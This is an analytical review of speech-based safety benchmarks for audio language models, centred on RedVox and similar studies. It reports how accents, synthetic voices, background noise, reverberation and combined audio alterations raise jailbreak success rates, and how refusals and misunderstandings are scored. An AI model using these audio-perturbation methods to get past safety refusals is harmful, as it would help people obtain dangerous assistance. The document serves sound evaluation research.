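RedVox seems to be the most complete collection of human recordings for safety tests so far. Savoldi and colleagues built it with 52 volunteer researchers from seven European institutions, who worked in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The volunteers started from two published lists of text, one with requests about crime, drugs, weapons, self-harm and sexual content, and one with stereotypes about social groups.

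Each volunteer received 30 to 40 entries, read the harmful part of each aloud and typed a short follow-up. In one example, the speaker says they want to set up an illegal gambling parlour, then asks in text for advice on how to do it. The team split the requests this way because earlier work had found that models understand instructions less well when everything arrives as speech, and they wanted to avoid getting many confused answers. As a result, RedVox never tests the most ordinary case for a voice assistant, in which a person speaks the whole request.

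For a second version of each entry, without a voice, the volunteers typed the full request and the team attached six seconds of silence or background noise. The team also ran the typed requests alone. GPT-5.5 then labelled each answer as safe, controversial or unsafe, and separately marked answers that were harmless only because of a misunderstanding. "Controversial" covers answers whose harm depends on the context, such as a discussion of weapons that are legal in some places.

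The table gives the rates for the eight models, rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | Unsafe, all languages | Controversial, all languages | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, worst other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime-2 | 1% | 3% | 0% | 2% (German) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2% | 9% | 1% | 4% (French) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3% | 13% | 2% | 5% (German) |
| Qwen3-Omni | 3% | 7% | 1% | 5% (German, Spanish, French) |
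| Gemma 4 | 5% | 12% | 2% | 8% (Spanish, Italian) |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10% | 13% | 5% | 19% (Spanish) |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 16% | 16% | 12% | 26% (Spanish) |
| Voxtral | 21% | 18% | 14% | 28% (Spanish, French) |

The three commercial models gave unsafe answers to at most 3.1% of requests, while the five models that anyone can download did so for 3.4% to 21%. Across all eight models, 5.1% of answers to English requests were unsafe, compared with 10.0% in the other four languages. Savoldi and colleagues think this is probably because developers have little material for safety training outside English.

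About three quarters of the entries behind these rates are typed requests with silence or noise attached, so the rates are weaker evidence about human voices than they seem. The team also compared the kinds of input separately, counting unsafe and controversial answers together. Spoken requests were the worst setting, with rates from about 10% to 44% depending on the model. The 44% rate was for Phi-4-Multimodal, whose developers had given it safety training and documented it more thoroughly than most. For most of the downloadable models, the rate was higher for text with a sound file than for text alone, and higher still for speech.

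Some of that rise is unrelated to voice. When the team attached silence or noise to the same typed requests, Voxtral's rate went up by as much as 20 points. Apparently, audio in the input can be enough to make a model less careful. The wording also differs, because the spoken version splits each request into a statement and a question. A model might well respond differently to someone who announces a plan than to someone who types a single question about it.

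RedVox also has no synthetic version of its recordings, so it cannot measure the gap between synthetic and human speech. When Voxtral answers a spoken request badly, a TTS voice reading the same sentence might have got the same answer. Anyone with access to the recordings could add synthetic versions, because the texts exist and software could read them aloud in an afternoon. The comparison would cover far more speakers than any matched test of harmful requests so far.

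RedVox contains only plain requests, not jailbreaks, and its public version has very few speakers in some languages. That version has 26 voices, with ten in English, seven in Italian, four in German and three each in French and Spanish. Spanish has the highest unsafe rate, alone or tied, for five of the eight models. The public version also differs most from the full set in Spanish, although the team found the difference negligible in size. The public version has roughly 850 spoken recordings, or about 33 per person. If answers to the same speaker are only weakly correlated (*r* = 0.05), the clustering formula gives an effective sample size of about 330.

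### Why so few people record harmful requests

The public version has 26 voices because half of the 52 volunteers refused to have theirs published. Savoldi and colleagues asked separately for consent to take part and consent to release the data, so people could join the study and keep their recordings private. The refusals cut the collection from 6,118 entries to 3,414. The models ranked almost identically on the full and public versions, which is reassuring about the results.

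The team then sent the volunteers a questionnaire asking how comfortable they were, from 1 to 5, with creating and releasing harmless and harmful content as text and as voice. Average comfort with text was 4 or higher, even for releasing harmful content. Average comfort with voice was lower, even for harmless content, and 61.5% said that releasing recordings of harmful content made them uncomfortable or very uncomfortable. The questionnaire's percentages are consistent with 39 replies, so 61.5% would be 24 people.

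Part of the discomfort came from saying the words. When asked whether pronouncing harmful content made them feel more personally responsible for it than writing it, 56.4% of participants said yes and another 23.1% said probably. Asked whether they feared that someone could identify their voice and connect it with the material, 43.6% said yes and 17.9% said probably. A few said it was hard to find a private place to say such things aloud.

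The volunteers who recorded the prompts work on speech or AI safety, were unpaid and knew why the recordings mattered. Members of the public would probably be less willing, so the available speakers are not representative of the population. Peng and colleagues recorded PhD students and Savoldi and colleagues recorded researchers, so both sets must have few elderly speakers and no children. Discomfort with the prompts might also affect the recordings, since someone who dislikes a sentence may read it quickly and flatly.

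The existing human recordings are hard to get. Peng and colleagues keep theirs private, and Qian and Li have released neither their data nor their code because they think releasing them would make harmful attacks easier to reproduce. Other teams therefore cannot run a new model on either set. RedVox uses gated access, which requires people who want the recordings to accept a licence and binding terms of use. The files carry no names, but a colleague who downloads them for a legitimate purpose may still recognise a speaker's voice.

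In the questionnaire, 48.7% of respondents said they wanted technology to anonymise their voices. Such software usually separates what a person says, and roughly how they say it, from the qualities that identify the speaker, then regenerates the speech in a different voice. An anonymised recording is therefore partly synthetic, because the speaker's timing and hesitations can survive but a synthesiser produces the sound.

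This should hardly matter for a cascaded system, but it might for a model that separates real from synthetic speech, as the one Labrak and colleagues studied did in its early layers. An accent and an unusual manner of speaking help to identify a person, so the better the software hides the speaker, the more it removes the features the tester wanted from a human recording.

Before release, the team that holds the original recordings can check whether anonymisation changes the results by running the same models on both sets and publishing both jailbreak rates. If the rates agree, the anonymised set is a fair substitute for the originals when testing those models. A model released later could still react differently, and only the holders of the originals could find out.

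Savoldi and colleagues suggest that developers submit their models to a platform that holds the recordings, so that no voice ever leaves it. This would have let them use all 52 voices, including those of people who refused to have their recordings published, but they did not have the long-term funding to run such a platform.

### Matched recordings outside safety

No matched set of harmful requests published in 2025 or 2026 seems to be larger than that of Peng and colleagues, which has 246 requests and six speakers. People are much more willing to record harmless sentences, so studies of speech recognition have more recordings to use.

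In *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) made synthetic copies of 507 Turkish recordings from Common Voice, a public collection that volunteers record on their own devices. The first version of each copy used a stock voice. Other versions used a clone of the original speaker's voice, or added the background noise and sound quality of the real recording. The researchers ran 6 speech recognisers, and later 19, on the real and synthetic versions and compared the word error rates.

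Their most useful idea is a measure of what a synthetic test set is worth. It is the number *n* of random real recordings that would give an equally wrong estimate:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\hat{W}(n) - W\big| = \big|W(S) - W\big|$$

*W* is the word error rate on all the real recordings, which is treated here as the true rate. *W(S)* is the rate on the synthetic set, and Ŵ(*n*) is the rate on *n* randomly chosen real recordings. The left side is the average error in estimating *W* from only *n* real recordings, and the right side is the error in estimating it from the synthetic set.

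With the stock voice of one widely used TTS system, 507 synthetic recordings were equivalent to about 9 real ones. The best version combined a clone of the speaker, made with a different system, with the real recording's background and sound quality. It was equivalent to 122 real recordings with 6 recognisers and 70 with 19. Both figures are uncertain, and the 95% interval for the larger one is 49 to 239. On a second Turkish collection, where the speakers' identities were certain, the equivalent number of real recordings rose from 8 for a stock voice to 54.

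Synthetic speech that sounds more like the speaker is not always a better substitute for human recordings. The system whose clones sounded most like the real speakers produced a test set only as useful as 3 human recordings. Its speech was too clear, and the word error rate was 10.2 points too low.

Synthetic speech preserved the order of the recognisers much better than their error rates. On Common Voice, the team's main group of six recognisers ranked the same on the human recordings as on every version made by the two TTS systems the team studied most closely. The models tested by Peng and colleagues also kept their order. In both studies, synthetic speech was fairly good for showing which system is better but less reliable for measuring how good each one is.

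The measure can also be applied to attack success rates. If the true rate is *p*, the rate from *n* random recordings differs from it by about 0.8 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) on average. SALMONN gave harmful answers to 33.5% of requests spoken by the six students and 38.6% of those spoken by the neutral synthetic voice. About 55 random human recordings would have the same average error of 5.1 points, so the whole synthetic test was about as accurate for SALMONN as 55 recordings. For Qwen2-Audio, the male synthetic voice gave 15.4% against a human rate of 7.2%, an error that fewer than ten recordings would match. If the synthetic and human rates happen to be very close for a single model, the estimated number of recordings becomes absurdly large, so Tuncer and colleagues average over several recognisers.

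They also checked whether the same sentences were hard in real and synthetic speech. The correlation between a sentence's difficulty in the two versions was 0.41 with a stock voice and 0.55 with a clone, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty in both. The tests of harmful requests give only totals, so two voices could each get harmful answers to 10 of 20 requests, with no request in common, and still have the same attack success rate.

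The software's output also varies from one run to the next. When Tuncer and colleagues generated the same cloned sentences again with a different random seed, the correlation between the two versions was only 0.69. A jailbreak test usually makes one file per request, so some of its successes and failures may depend on which version the software produced.

A smaller comparison is closer to how people use assistants. *VoxMind* (2026) describes a spoken assistant that can call software tools, and its developers gave it 150 harmless queries in a synthetic and a human voice. On the two measures of how well it handled them, it scored 93.3% and 67.3% with the synthetic voice and 86.0% and 60.7% with the human one, a gap of about 10 queries on each measure. But 60 of the human recordings contained deliberate stuttering, hesitation or background noise. If those 60 account for the whole gap, the assistant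 would have handled ordinary human speech as well as synthetic speech.

### Read and spontaneous speech

All the human recordings of harmful requests described so far are read or acted. Even in RedVox, which aims for natural conditions, volunteers read the harmful part from a text. None of the speakers in these recordings is someone who wants something and is working out how to ask for it.

Listeners can hear what synthetic speech lacks when they compare it with less formal recordings. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), three people listened to pairs of clips with the same words, one real and one synthetic, and picked the one they thought was real. The real clips included meeting conversations and radio traffic between pilots and controllers. All three mentioned background sounds that only the real clips had, such as other people talking. They also noticed that real speakers changed speed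 within a sentence and followed the punctuation, while the synthetic voices usually kept a steady pace. Two noticed breathing and microphone noise, and two found the synthetic emotions flatter. *SpokenUS* (2026) also reports that plain synthetic versions of customer dialogues lacked stumbles and emotional variation.

Human speech also loses some of these features when it is read aloud. A recording of someone reading a list of requests still contains breaths and room sound, but the reader keeps a fairly even pace and has no reason to search for a word. Speech read aloud therefore probably falls between synthetic and spontaneous speech. VITA's answers to ordinary questions got much worse when the speech contained "uh", but nobody knows how hesitations affect the refusals of such models.

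Spontaneous speech is hard to test with the usual matched design, which starts from a script. If two people ask for the same thing in their own words, a difference between their results could come from the words or from the voices. A tester can instead start from a recording, as the listening test did. A volunteer gets a goal, such as persuading the assistant to help with a charity scam, and asks for it however they like. Someone transcribes the recording, including every "uh" and false start, and TTS software reads the transcript. Both versions then contain the same words, which the volunteer chose.

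This design has drawbacks that a script avoids. A volunteer who invents a harmful request may feel even more responsible for it than one who reads it out, and the questionnaire suggests that reading is already hard for many people. A transcript also cannot record everything, so the synthetic version would reproduce where the speaker hesitated but not the hesitant tone. On the other hand, a tester would not need many recordings from each person. If 60 people each made one request of their own, no two recordings would share a speaker or a script, so all 60 would count as independent samples.

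## Simulated and real accents, rooms and microphones

Even a volunteer who makes a request in their own words speaks with one accent, in one room, into one microphone. Testers can simulate other conditions by choosing an accent setting in TTS software, or by adding noise or a computed echo to a recording. They can also collect real variation by recording people with different accents, in different rooms and on different devices.

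Simulation changes one thing at a time, so it is good for finding what a model is sensitive to. It can't show how often a problem occurs in real use, because the tester chose the conditions. Real recordings can show how often a model fails for the people and places in the sample, but the cause of a failure is harder to find because real speakers and rooms differ in many ways at once.

### What an accent setting changes

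The largest reported effects of accent on harmful answers come from synthetic voices. In *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025) had TTS software read 400 harmful requests from AdvBench to five models that anyone can download. They used Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained to recognise unsafe text, to classify the answers.

The team used software to produce both its "natural" and its "synthetic" accented voices. The "natural" voices were trained on English from Australia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Singapore and South Africa. The "synthetic" voices were built to read other languages, such as Japanese or Arabic, and the team gave them English text to read.

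Only the foreign-language voices made much difference. The five models gave harmful answers to 2.0% of requests on average with American voices and about 2.5% with the six accented-English voices, with no accent above 3.2%. The average for the foreign-language voices was 11.4%. The rate was 2.8% for Chinese voices, 6.0% for Tamil, and between 13.1% and 19.3% for Korean, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Japanese.

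A voice built for Japanese has to pronounce English text with Japanese sounds. A Japanese person who speaks English has learned at least some of its sounds and rhythm, and may sound nothing like that voice. Roh and colleagues also published no word error rates for the foreign-language voices, so it is unclear how much of the English a listener could follow. Their accented-English voices imitate real accents more closely, and had almost no effect.

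There is also the question of how many voices stand for an accent. The team used one voice for each accented-English accent and two for each foreign language. A simple model of the rate for speaker *s* with accent *a* shows the problem:

$$\text{rate}_{a,s} = \mu + A_a + B_s$$

Here μ is the average rate, *A* is the effect of the accent and *B* is the effect of the speaker. With one voice per accent, a tester can measure only the sum of *A* and *B*, however many requests use that voice. Separating them requires several speakers with the same accent, so that their individual effects average out.

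The choice of speaker can have a large effect on attack success. In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) altered spoken harmful requests in 20 ways, three of which they call celebrity accents. These imitate Kanye West, Donald Trump and Lucy Liu, so they differ mainly in speaker. Compared with the unaltered synthetic voice, the attack success rate of SALMONN 7B was 12.8 points higher with the West imitation, 3.3 points higher with the Trump imitation and 5.9 points lower with the Liu imitation. All three celebrities are American, but if each voice had represented a different country, this range of almost 19 points would have looked like a large accent effect.

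Real speakers who share an accent label also differ in ways that no setting covers. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, call national labels such as "Kenyan English" coarse, because speech also varies with region, ethnicity and class. Some of that variation is in grammar and vocabulary, but a synthetic voice reading a script in standard English can change only the pronunciation.

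### People with accents

RedVox includes a comparison of real speakers. Of the 18 volunteers who recorded its English requests, 5 were native speakers and 13 were not. Savoldi and colleagues used all 18, including those whose recordings they could not publish. They ranked the answers to spoken requests from best to worst: a safe answer that showed understanding, a harmless misunderstanding, a controversial answer and an unsafe one. They then asked whether non-native speakers got worse answers, and measured the gap as

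$$\text{effect size} = P(\text{non-native answer is worse}) - P(\text{native answer is worse})$$

for a randomly chosen pair of answers, one from each group. A value of 0 means no difference, and 1 means that every answer to a non-native speaker was worse.

The difference was not statistically significant for two of the eight models. For three more it was significant, but the effect size was below 0.1, which the team considers negligible. Gemma 4 and Voxtral showed small effects, and OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 showed by far the largest, at 0.346.

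Savoldi and colleagues attribute the result for OpenAI's model to misunderstanding. About 98% of the model's answers to English requests in RedVox, spoken and typed together, were either safe with understanding or harmless misunderstandings. When only two outcomes are possible, the effect size equals the difference between the groups' rates. So if the model's answers to speech alone follow the same pattern, it misunderstood non-native speakers about 35 percentage points more often than native ones. It is fair to count this as worse treatment, as the scale does, but it doesn't mean that non-native speakers got more harmful help.

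The significance tests are less reliable than the effect sizes. The team used a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of answers and treats each answer as independent. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) warn in *VIBE*, a study of how voices change models' answers, that assuming independence exaggerates significance when one speaker contributes many answers. Their test shuffles the accent labels among speakers 10,000 times, keeping each speaker's answers together, and counts how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one.

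RedVox started from 531 English texts and 18 speakers, or about 30 recordings per speaker, so apparently only one speaker read each request. The native and non-native speakers therefore read different requests, which may explain some of the difference between their results. If answers to the same speaker are weakly correlated (0.05), the roughly 150 native recordings count as about 60 independent ones, and the roughly 380 non-native recordings as about 160. A one-sided test would then have only an even chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points, assuming about a fifth of requests get harmful answers.

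Roh and colleagues therefore found a large effect in some synthetic voices, while Savoldi and colleagues found little in real ones. Several explanations are possible, and they don't exclude one another:

- **The synthetic accents are artefacts.** The data of Roh and colleagues support this best, because their more realistic voices scored close to the American ones.
- **RedVox had too few speakers.** The foreign-language voices scored about 9 points above the American voices. RedVox could easily have missed a gap that size, though it would probably have noticed the 17 points of the Japanese voices.
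- **The real accents were milder.** RedVox's non-native speakers were proficient researchers at European institutions, who probably use English at work every day.
- **The tasks differ.** RedVox's volunteers spoke only the harmful part and typed a follow-up question, so some of each request always arrived intact. The requests of Roh and colleagues arrived entirely as sound.

The first explanation probably matters most, but nobody has tested it directly. A team could do so by having 20 Japanese and 20 Arabic speakers read the same AdvBench requests and comparing the recordings with the synthetic voices. Peng and colleagues recorded six speakers but published only the average, so their results can't be used for this test.

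### Being misheard and being treated differently

An accent can change a model's answer because the model misrecognizes the words, or because it recognizes them correctly but responds differently to the speaker.

Speech recognition is much less accurate for some groups of real speakers than for others. Cunningham and colleagues cite word error rates of 5% for Standard American English and 35% for African American Language. They took both figures from earlier research rather than their own tests, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. If a request to a cascaded system is harmful only because of two particular words, and errors fall on words at random, the recogniser would get both words right about 90% of the time (0.95²) for the first group and 42% (0.65²) for the second. The model would then seem safer for the second group simply because the recogniser had misheard them.

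For VIBE, Lin and colleagues used recordings of 406 people reading the same paragraph in English, their second language. The speakers had six native languages between them. The researchers gave each recording to 12 models with open-ended tasks, such as suggesting three hobbies for the speaker, writing them a short story or assessing them as a job candidate. Another language model picked out the attributes in each answer, such as the hobby or the recommended salary, and a human checker agreed with 97.2% of its choices.

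To see whether the answers depended on the accent, the team compared how often each attribute appeared for each group:

$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{1-\frac{1}{G}} \cdot \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v} \big|P_g(v) - \bar{P}(v)\big|$$

*G* is the number of groups, P_g(v) is the share of answers to group *g* that contain value *v* (a hobby, for example), and P̄(v) is that share averaged over the groups. The score is 0 if every group gets the same mix of answers and 100 if no two groups have an answer in common.

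Averaged over the 12 models, the score for accent was 12.3 on the hobby task and 2.3 on the job assessment. Some of that is chance, since there are only about 68 speakers per native language. For example, the smallest Qwen2.5-Omni model scored 14.2 on hobbies, but the effect was not significant. Accent had a significant effect in 19 of the 60 combinations of model and task. So a real accent alone can change how some models respond to the same words. The low score on the job assessment is not strong evidence that models ignore accent there, because most models gave nearly everyone average competence ratings and average pay.

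Refusals varied less. The refusal score never rose above 6.6 for any model or task, and Lin and colleagues conclude that refusal rates are similar across accents and genders. For six groups, a score of 6.6 means that the groups' refusal rates differ from their mean by an average of 5.5 percentage points. That would be small if models refused half of all requests, but these tasks are harmless and models should rarely refuse them. How a model responds to a request for hobbies is also weak evidence of how it treats a request for a weapon. The study compares second-language speakers with each other but not with native speakers.

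### From the mouth to the model

Most tests of spoken jailbreaks send an audio file straight to the model. A person's voice goes through several stages first, which can be summarised as

$$y = D(h * x + n)$$

where *x* is the sound leaving the speaker's mouth and *y* is what the model receives. The room turns *x* into *h* ∗ *x*, the direct sound plus thousands of fainter, delayed copies that bounce off the walls and furniture. The term *n* is every other sound that reaches the microphone, such as a television or a second person talking. *D* is everything the device and network do to the signal: the microphone's own limits, the phone's noise suppression, and the compression that makes the audio small enough to send. When a tester uploads a clean TTS file, the model receives *x* itself.

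Distance changes the mix of voice and room. The direct sound weakens in proportion to the distance, while the reflections stay roughly as loud throughout the room. Moving a microphone from 10 centimetres to 1 metre cuts the direct sound by

$$20\log_{10}\left(\frac{1}{0.1}\right) = 20 \text{ decibels}$$

which is a tenth of the original sound pressure. Shen and colleagues played their recordings to a phone from 10 centimetres away, about as close as someone holding a phone to their mouth. A smart speaker on a kitchen shelf is usually much farther from the person talking.

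Simulations usually leave out the ways these stages affect one another. People in a noisy room speak louder and at a higher pitch (the Lombard effect), so the noise changes *x* as well as *n*. Mixing café noise into a calm recording leaves the speaker sounding calm in a loud café. This matters for safety tests because delivery alone can change a model's answers, as Qian and Li found with Qwen2-Audio.

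### Added noise and computed rooms

In the broadest test of simulated changes, Cheng and colleagues made synthetic recordings of 4,700 harmful questions and altered each one in 20 ways, changing properties such as speed, pitch, loudness, emotion and background noise. They counted a jailbreak as successful if Llama Guard 3 classified the answer as harmful and it was longer than 50 words.

Whether background noise made a model more or less safe depended on the model. On the 2,497 more explicit questions, each of the three noises tested (a crowd, machinery and white noise) raised the attack success rate for SALMONN 13B by 22 to 29 points, from 31.3%. All three lowered the rate for Qwen2-Audio by 5 to 8 points, from 16.8%, though this may only mean that the model made out less of the speech.

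GPT-4o-Audio gave harmful answers to under 1% of the unaltered questions, and no single alteration raised the rate by more than 1.7 points. The team tested it on a smaller set to save money. Its rates change in steps of about 0.4 points, which suggests roughly 250 questions, so the largest rise was about four more harmful answers. When the team could try many combinations of alterations on each question and needed only one to work, the rate rose from 0.7% to 8.4%.

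Cheng and colleagues also examined how the alterations affect internal representations at different stages of three open models. They used t-SNE, which plots complex data as points in two dimensions, with similar items close together. In the output of each model's audio encoder, the recordings grouped more by type of alteration than by what the speaker said. In Qwen2-Audio, by layer 8 the recordings grouped by meaning, and by layer 31 the altered recordings lay close to the originals.

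Labrak and colleagues found a similar pattern in their model, which kept real and synthetic speech apart in its early layers and nearly merged them by the last. In both cases the sound of the recording is easy to detect in the early layers, so a clean file and a noisy one are different inputs even when the words are identical. However, a t-SNE map can exaggerate the separation between groups, and it doesn't show whether the difference affects the model's refusals.

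Roh and colleagues report much larger effects from altering sound by computer. They altered their accented-English voices in five ways, adding an echo, an imitation of whispering, or reverberation that imitates an ordinary room, a railway setting or the resonance of a musical instrument. They measured how many words the speech recogniser Whisper large-v3 got wrong on the altered recordings. The table shows averages over the six accents, and the attack success rates are also averaged over the five models.

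| Alteration | Word error rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 2.5% |
| Imitation of whispering | 67% | 3.9% |
| Echo | 13% | 10.9% |
| Railway | 74% | 28.2% |
| Ordinary room | 73% | 32.5% |
| Musical instrument | 33% | 35.4% |

The team concludes that alterations that cause more transcription errors also make attacks succeed more often. The table supports this only loosely. The musical instrument caused fewer than half as many errors as the ordinary room but had a higher attack success rate. The whispering figure comes mostly from the Kenyan voice, whose word error rate was 346%, which means the recogniser wrote down many words nobody had spoken. The other five voices averaged 11%.

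The jump from 2.5% to 32.5% probably doesn't carry over to the ordinary rooms where people talk to assistants, because the simulation is likely harsher than most of them. A recogniser that got 73% of the words wrong in a normal living room would be useless, and people do use these products at home. It is also odd that the models gave so many answers judged harmful when they presumably recognised so few of the words. The average word error rate may hide a share of recordings that came through almost perfectly, and those might account for the successes. The judge, Llama Guard 3, may also have marked confused answers as harmful. Roh and colleagues compared it with human labels on 50 answers in each of five languages, but only for the echo and never for English or for reverberation, where the rates were highest.

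RedVox also includes ambient noise and babble (many people talking at once), but they accompany typed requests, so the noise never covers any speech. RedVox therefore doesn't test whether a model refuses a spoken request when a television is on behind the speaker.

### Playing recordings aloud, and the recordings that testers drop

In over-the-air playback, a tester plays the audio through a loudspeaker into a microphone. This tests a synthetic voice with a real room, distance and microphone. Qian and Li tried it on a small scale, playing recordings from a smartphone one metre away in a quiet room. The models still gave some harmful answers, but less often than when they received the file directly. Qian and Li don't have complete, checked counts of the trials, so they give no rates and call the result a descriptive pilot.

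Qian and Li's recordings worked less often when played in a real room, whereas Roh and colleagues found that simulating a room raised success rates. But the studies had different baselines. Qian and Li's recordings owed much of their success to panicked or commanding delivery, and playing them through a phone speaker a metre away may have blurred the pitch and loudness that convey it. Roh and colleagues' clean recordings almost never worked, so their success rates could hardly fall further. Still, the difference is a reason not to treat the simulated-room figures as a forecast for real rooms.

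Playing recorded speech through a small loudspeaker adds distortion that a live voice does not have. To study how a room affects a human voice without this distortion, a tester could record a person with two microphones at once, one near the mouth and one across the room. Both microphones capture the same utterance, so the recordings differ only in distance and device.

Even human recordings are cleaner than speech in real use by the time they reach a model. Savoldi and colleagues ran speech-detection software on the RedVox recordings and removed 32, about 2% of the spoken requests, in which it found no speech, for instance because a microphone had failed. Removing empty files is sensible, but the software can also miss someone who speaks softly or sits far from a poor microphone, and a voice assistant would still have to deal with that person.

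Qian and Li also filtered their synthetic recordings, removing three requests because a transcript differed from the script in at least 5% of the words, and they set every recording to the same loudness. Both steps make sense in an experiment about tone of voice, but they remove the quiet and hard-to-follow speech that an assistant is most likely to mishear.

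## Refusal, misunderstanding and harmful compliance

Models also mishear some of the recordings that testers keep. A model that mishears a harmful request usually gives a harmless reply, which most scoring methods count as good behaviour. That reply is weak evidence of what the model would have done if it had understood, and a user can ask again more slowly.

### Three outcomes and a two-way score

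An answer to a harmful request is a refusal if the model understood the request and declined it. If the answer is harmless only because the model misunderstood, it is safe by accident. If the answer helps towards the harmful goal, it is harmful compliance.

The attack success rate depends only on the second question. If *R* answers are refusals, *A* are safe by accident and *C* are harmful compliance, then

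$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{C}{R + A + C}$$

The attack success rate is the same whether a model refuses a harmful request or misunderstands it. Suppose two models each receive 100 harmful requests. The first refuses 88, misunderstands 2 and helps with 10. The second refuses 30, misunderstands 60 and helps with 10. Both have an attack success rate of 10%, although the second model helped with a quarter of the requests it understood.

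A few answers fit none of the three outcomes. A model can misunderstand a request and still say something harmful. Savoldi and colleagues found that only 0.34% of all answers in their tests were both unrelated to the request and at least controversial. They classified these answers by their harm. A model can also understand a request and dodge it, for example by changing the subject, which can look just like a misunderstanding to someone who sees only the answer.

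### How misunderstandings end up among the refusals

The easiest way to count refusals is to search each answer for set phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". Chen and colleagues did this in 2024 for the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, which they gave to voice assistants as text and as synthetic speech. The table shows the assistants' refusal rates and their scores, from 1 to 5, on ordinary spoken questions.

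| Assistant | Refused, typed | Refused, spoken | Answers to ordinary spoken questions (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascaded (Whisper and Llama 3.1) | 96.5% | 98.1% | 4.53 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | not tested | 98.7% | 4.78 |
| DiVA | 99.2% | 98.3% | 3.67 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 96.7% | 96.7% | 3.74 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 92.9% | 57.5% | 2.32 |
| Mini-Omni | 86.4% | 37.1% | 1.95 |
| VITA | 95.2% | 26.7% | 3.38 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 98.5% | 11.4% | 3.70 |

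LLaMA-Omni used a refusal phrase for almost every typed request but for only 59 of the 520 spoken ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that several assistants answer malicious requests directly when they are spoken, and for LLaMA-Omni that is probably right in most cases. It answered ordinary spoken questions about as well as Qwen2-Audio, so it seems to follow speech reasonably well. In tests by Peng and colleagues, a judge that read the answers rated most of LLaMA-Omni's responses to a similar list of requests as harmful.

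The conclusion is much less certain for Mini-Omni. It scores 1.95 out of 5 on ordinary questions, so its replies are often nonsense. A search for refusal phrases cannot distinguish nonsense from harmful compliance, because neither contains a refusal phrase.

The high refusal rates may include misunderstandings. A search for refusal phrases counts "Sorry, I cannot understand what you said, could you repeat it?" as a refusal, although the model has only asked to hear the request again. Qwen2-Audio had the same refusal rate for typed and spoken requests, but that rate doesn't distinguish genuine refusals of spoken requests from apologies for not having understood them. The search can also miss refusals in unusual words, and it can count an answer as a refusal when the model apologizes but then gives the harmful help.

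A judge that reads the whole answer avoids many of these mistakes, but its rules can introduce others. In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) tested nine audio models with harmful requests in synthetic speech and used GPT-4.1 to label each answer as refused, deflected (off-topic) or jailbroken. They instructed GPT-4.1 to treat an empty answer as a refusal, following the rules of JailbreakBench, the source of their requests, on the reasoning that silence suggests the model declined to engage.

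A model may give an empty answer because it is refusing a request, but a software fault or audio that it could not process would produce the same result. Ceccatelli and colleagues also gave the models spoken maths problems, and Gemma 3n gave no answer to 91.0% of them, which can hardly be a safety decision. The same model was counted as refusing 95.0% of the harmful requests in a single language. Most of those refusals may well be real, since the model transcribed speech accurately and carried out more than half of the matching harmless requests. Readers can't check this, though, because the published rate combines spoken refusals with empty answers.

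The judge can also misclassify answers when it reads a transcript instead of hearing the request. Savoldi and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-5.5, Whisper's transcript of the recording, the typed part of the request and the model's answer. They chose a judge that reads text because models that judge audio directly still perform worse. One spoken request in RedVox is about buying an unregistered firearm. If Whisper transcribes "firearm" as "farm", a model that heard "firearm" and refused will seem to be talking about something else, so the judge may mark a genuine refusal as safe by accident. A model that also heard "farm" and explained how to register land will seem to have understood the request, so its misunderstanding will count as safe.

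Whisper and the tested model are more likely to make the same mistake if they share a design. Chen and colleagues report that Qwen2-Audio, one of the eight models tested with RedVox, uses a version of Whisper to process sound. A judge that relies on Whisper may therefore miss some of Qwen2-Audio's misunderstandings. Ceccatelli and colleagues avoid this problem by giving their judge the written versions of each request instead of a transcript.

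Transcript errors can make a judge model distinguish less clearly between safe and harmful dialogues, and can also make it rank the harmful ones incorrectly. Ivry and Watanabe tested how often judge models ordered five levels of harm correctly, comparing each of the ten possible pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash ordered all ten pairs correctly when given the true scripts, but only four when given transcripts from a large Whisper model. Given the audio as well as the transcripts, it ordered eight correctly.

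Missing verdicts are a smaller source of error. OpenAI's content filter stopped GPT-5.5 from judging about 300 of the more than 62,000 answers in the RedVox tests. Savoldi and colleagues read 50 of these, found them all safe, and labelled the whole group as safe answers in which the model had understood the request. This barely affects the results because there were so few cases, but if a filter blocked more answers, the same approach would count many unread answers as refusals.

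### Two schemes for labelling answers

The four labels of Savoldi and colleagues (safe, safe by accident, controversial and unsafe), the three similar-looking labels of Ceccatelli and colleagues, and the phrase search classify several kinds of answer differently. The entries marked "probably" are inferred from the wording of the definitions, which don't mention these cases.

| The model's answer | Phrase search | Ceccatelli and colleagues | Savoldi and colleagues |
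|---|---|---|---|
| Understands and declines | refusal | refused | safe |
| Mishears and gives harmless advice | not a refusal | deflected | safe by accident |
| Apologises and asks the user to repeat | refusal | probably deflected | safe by accident or controversial |
| Is empty | not a refusal | refused | probably safe by accident |
| Understands and changes the subject | not a refusal | deflected | probably safe by accident |
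| Discusses the topic without clearly helping | not a refusal | probably jailbroken | controversial |
| Gives the harmful help | not a refusal | jailbroken | unsafe |

"Deflected" is broader than "safe by accident" because it covers any off-topic answer, whatever the cause. "Jailbroken" is also broader than "unsafe", since it includes partial help and there is no separate label for borderline answers.

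Savoldi and colleagues also planned to label refusals, but dropped the label. Almost a third of the published RedVox entries are stereotypes, and the best answer to a stereotype is often an argument against it, which isn't a refusal in the ordinary sense. Their "safe" label therefore covers both refusals and answers that argue against the prompt.

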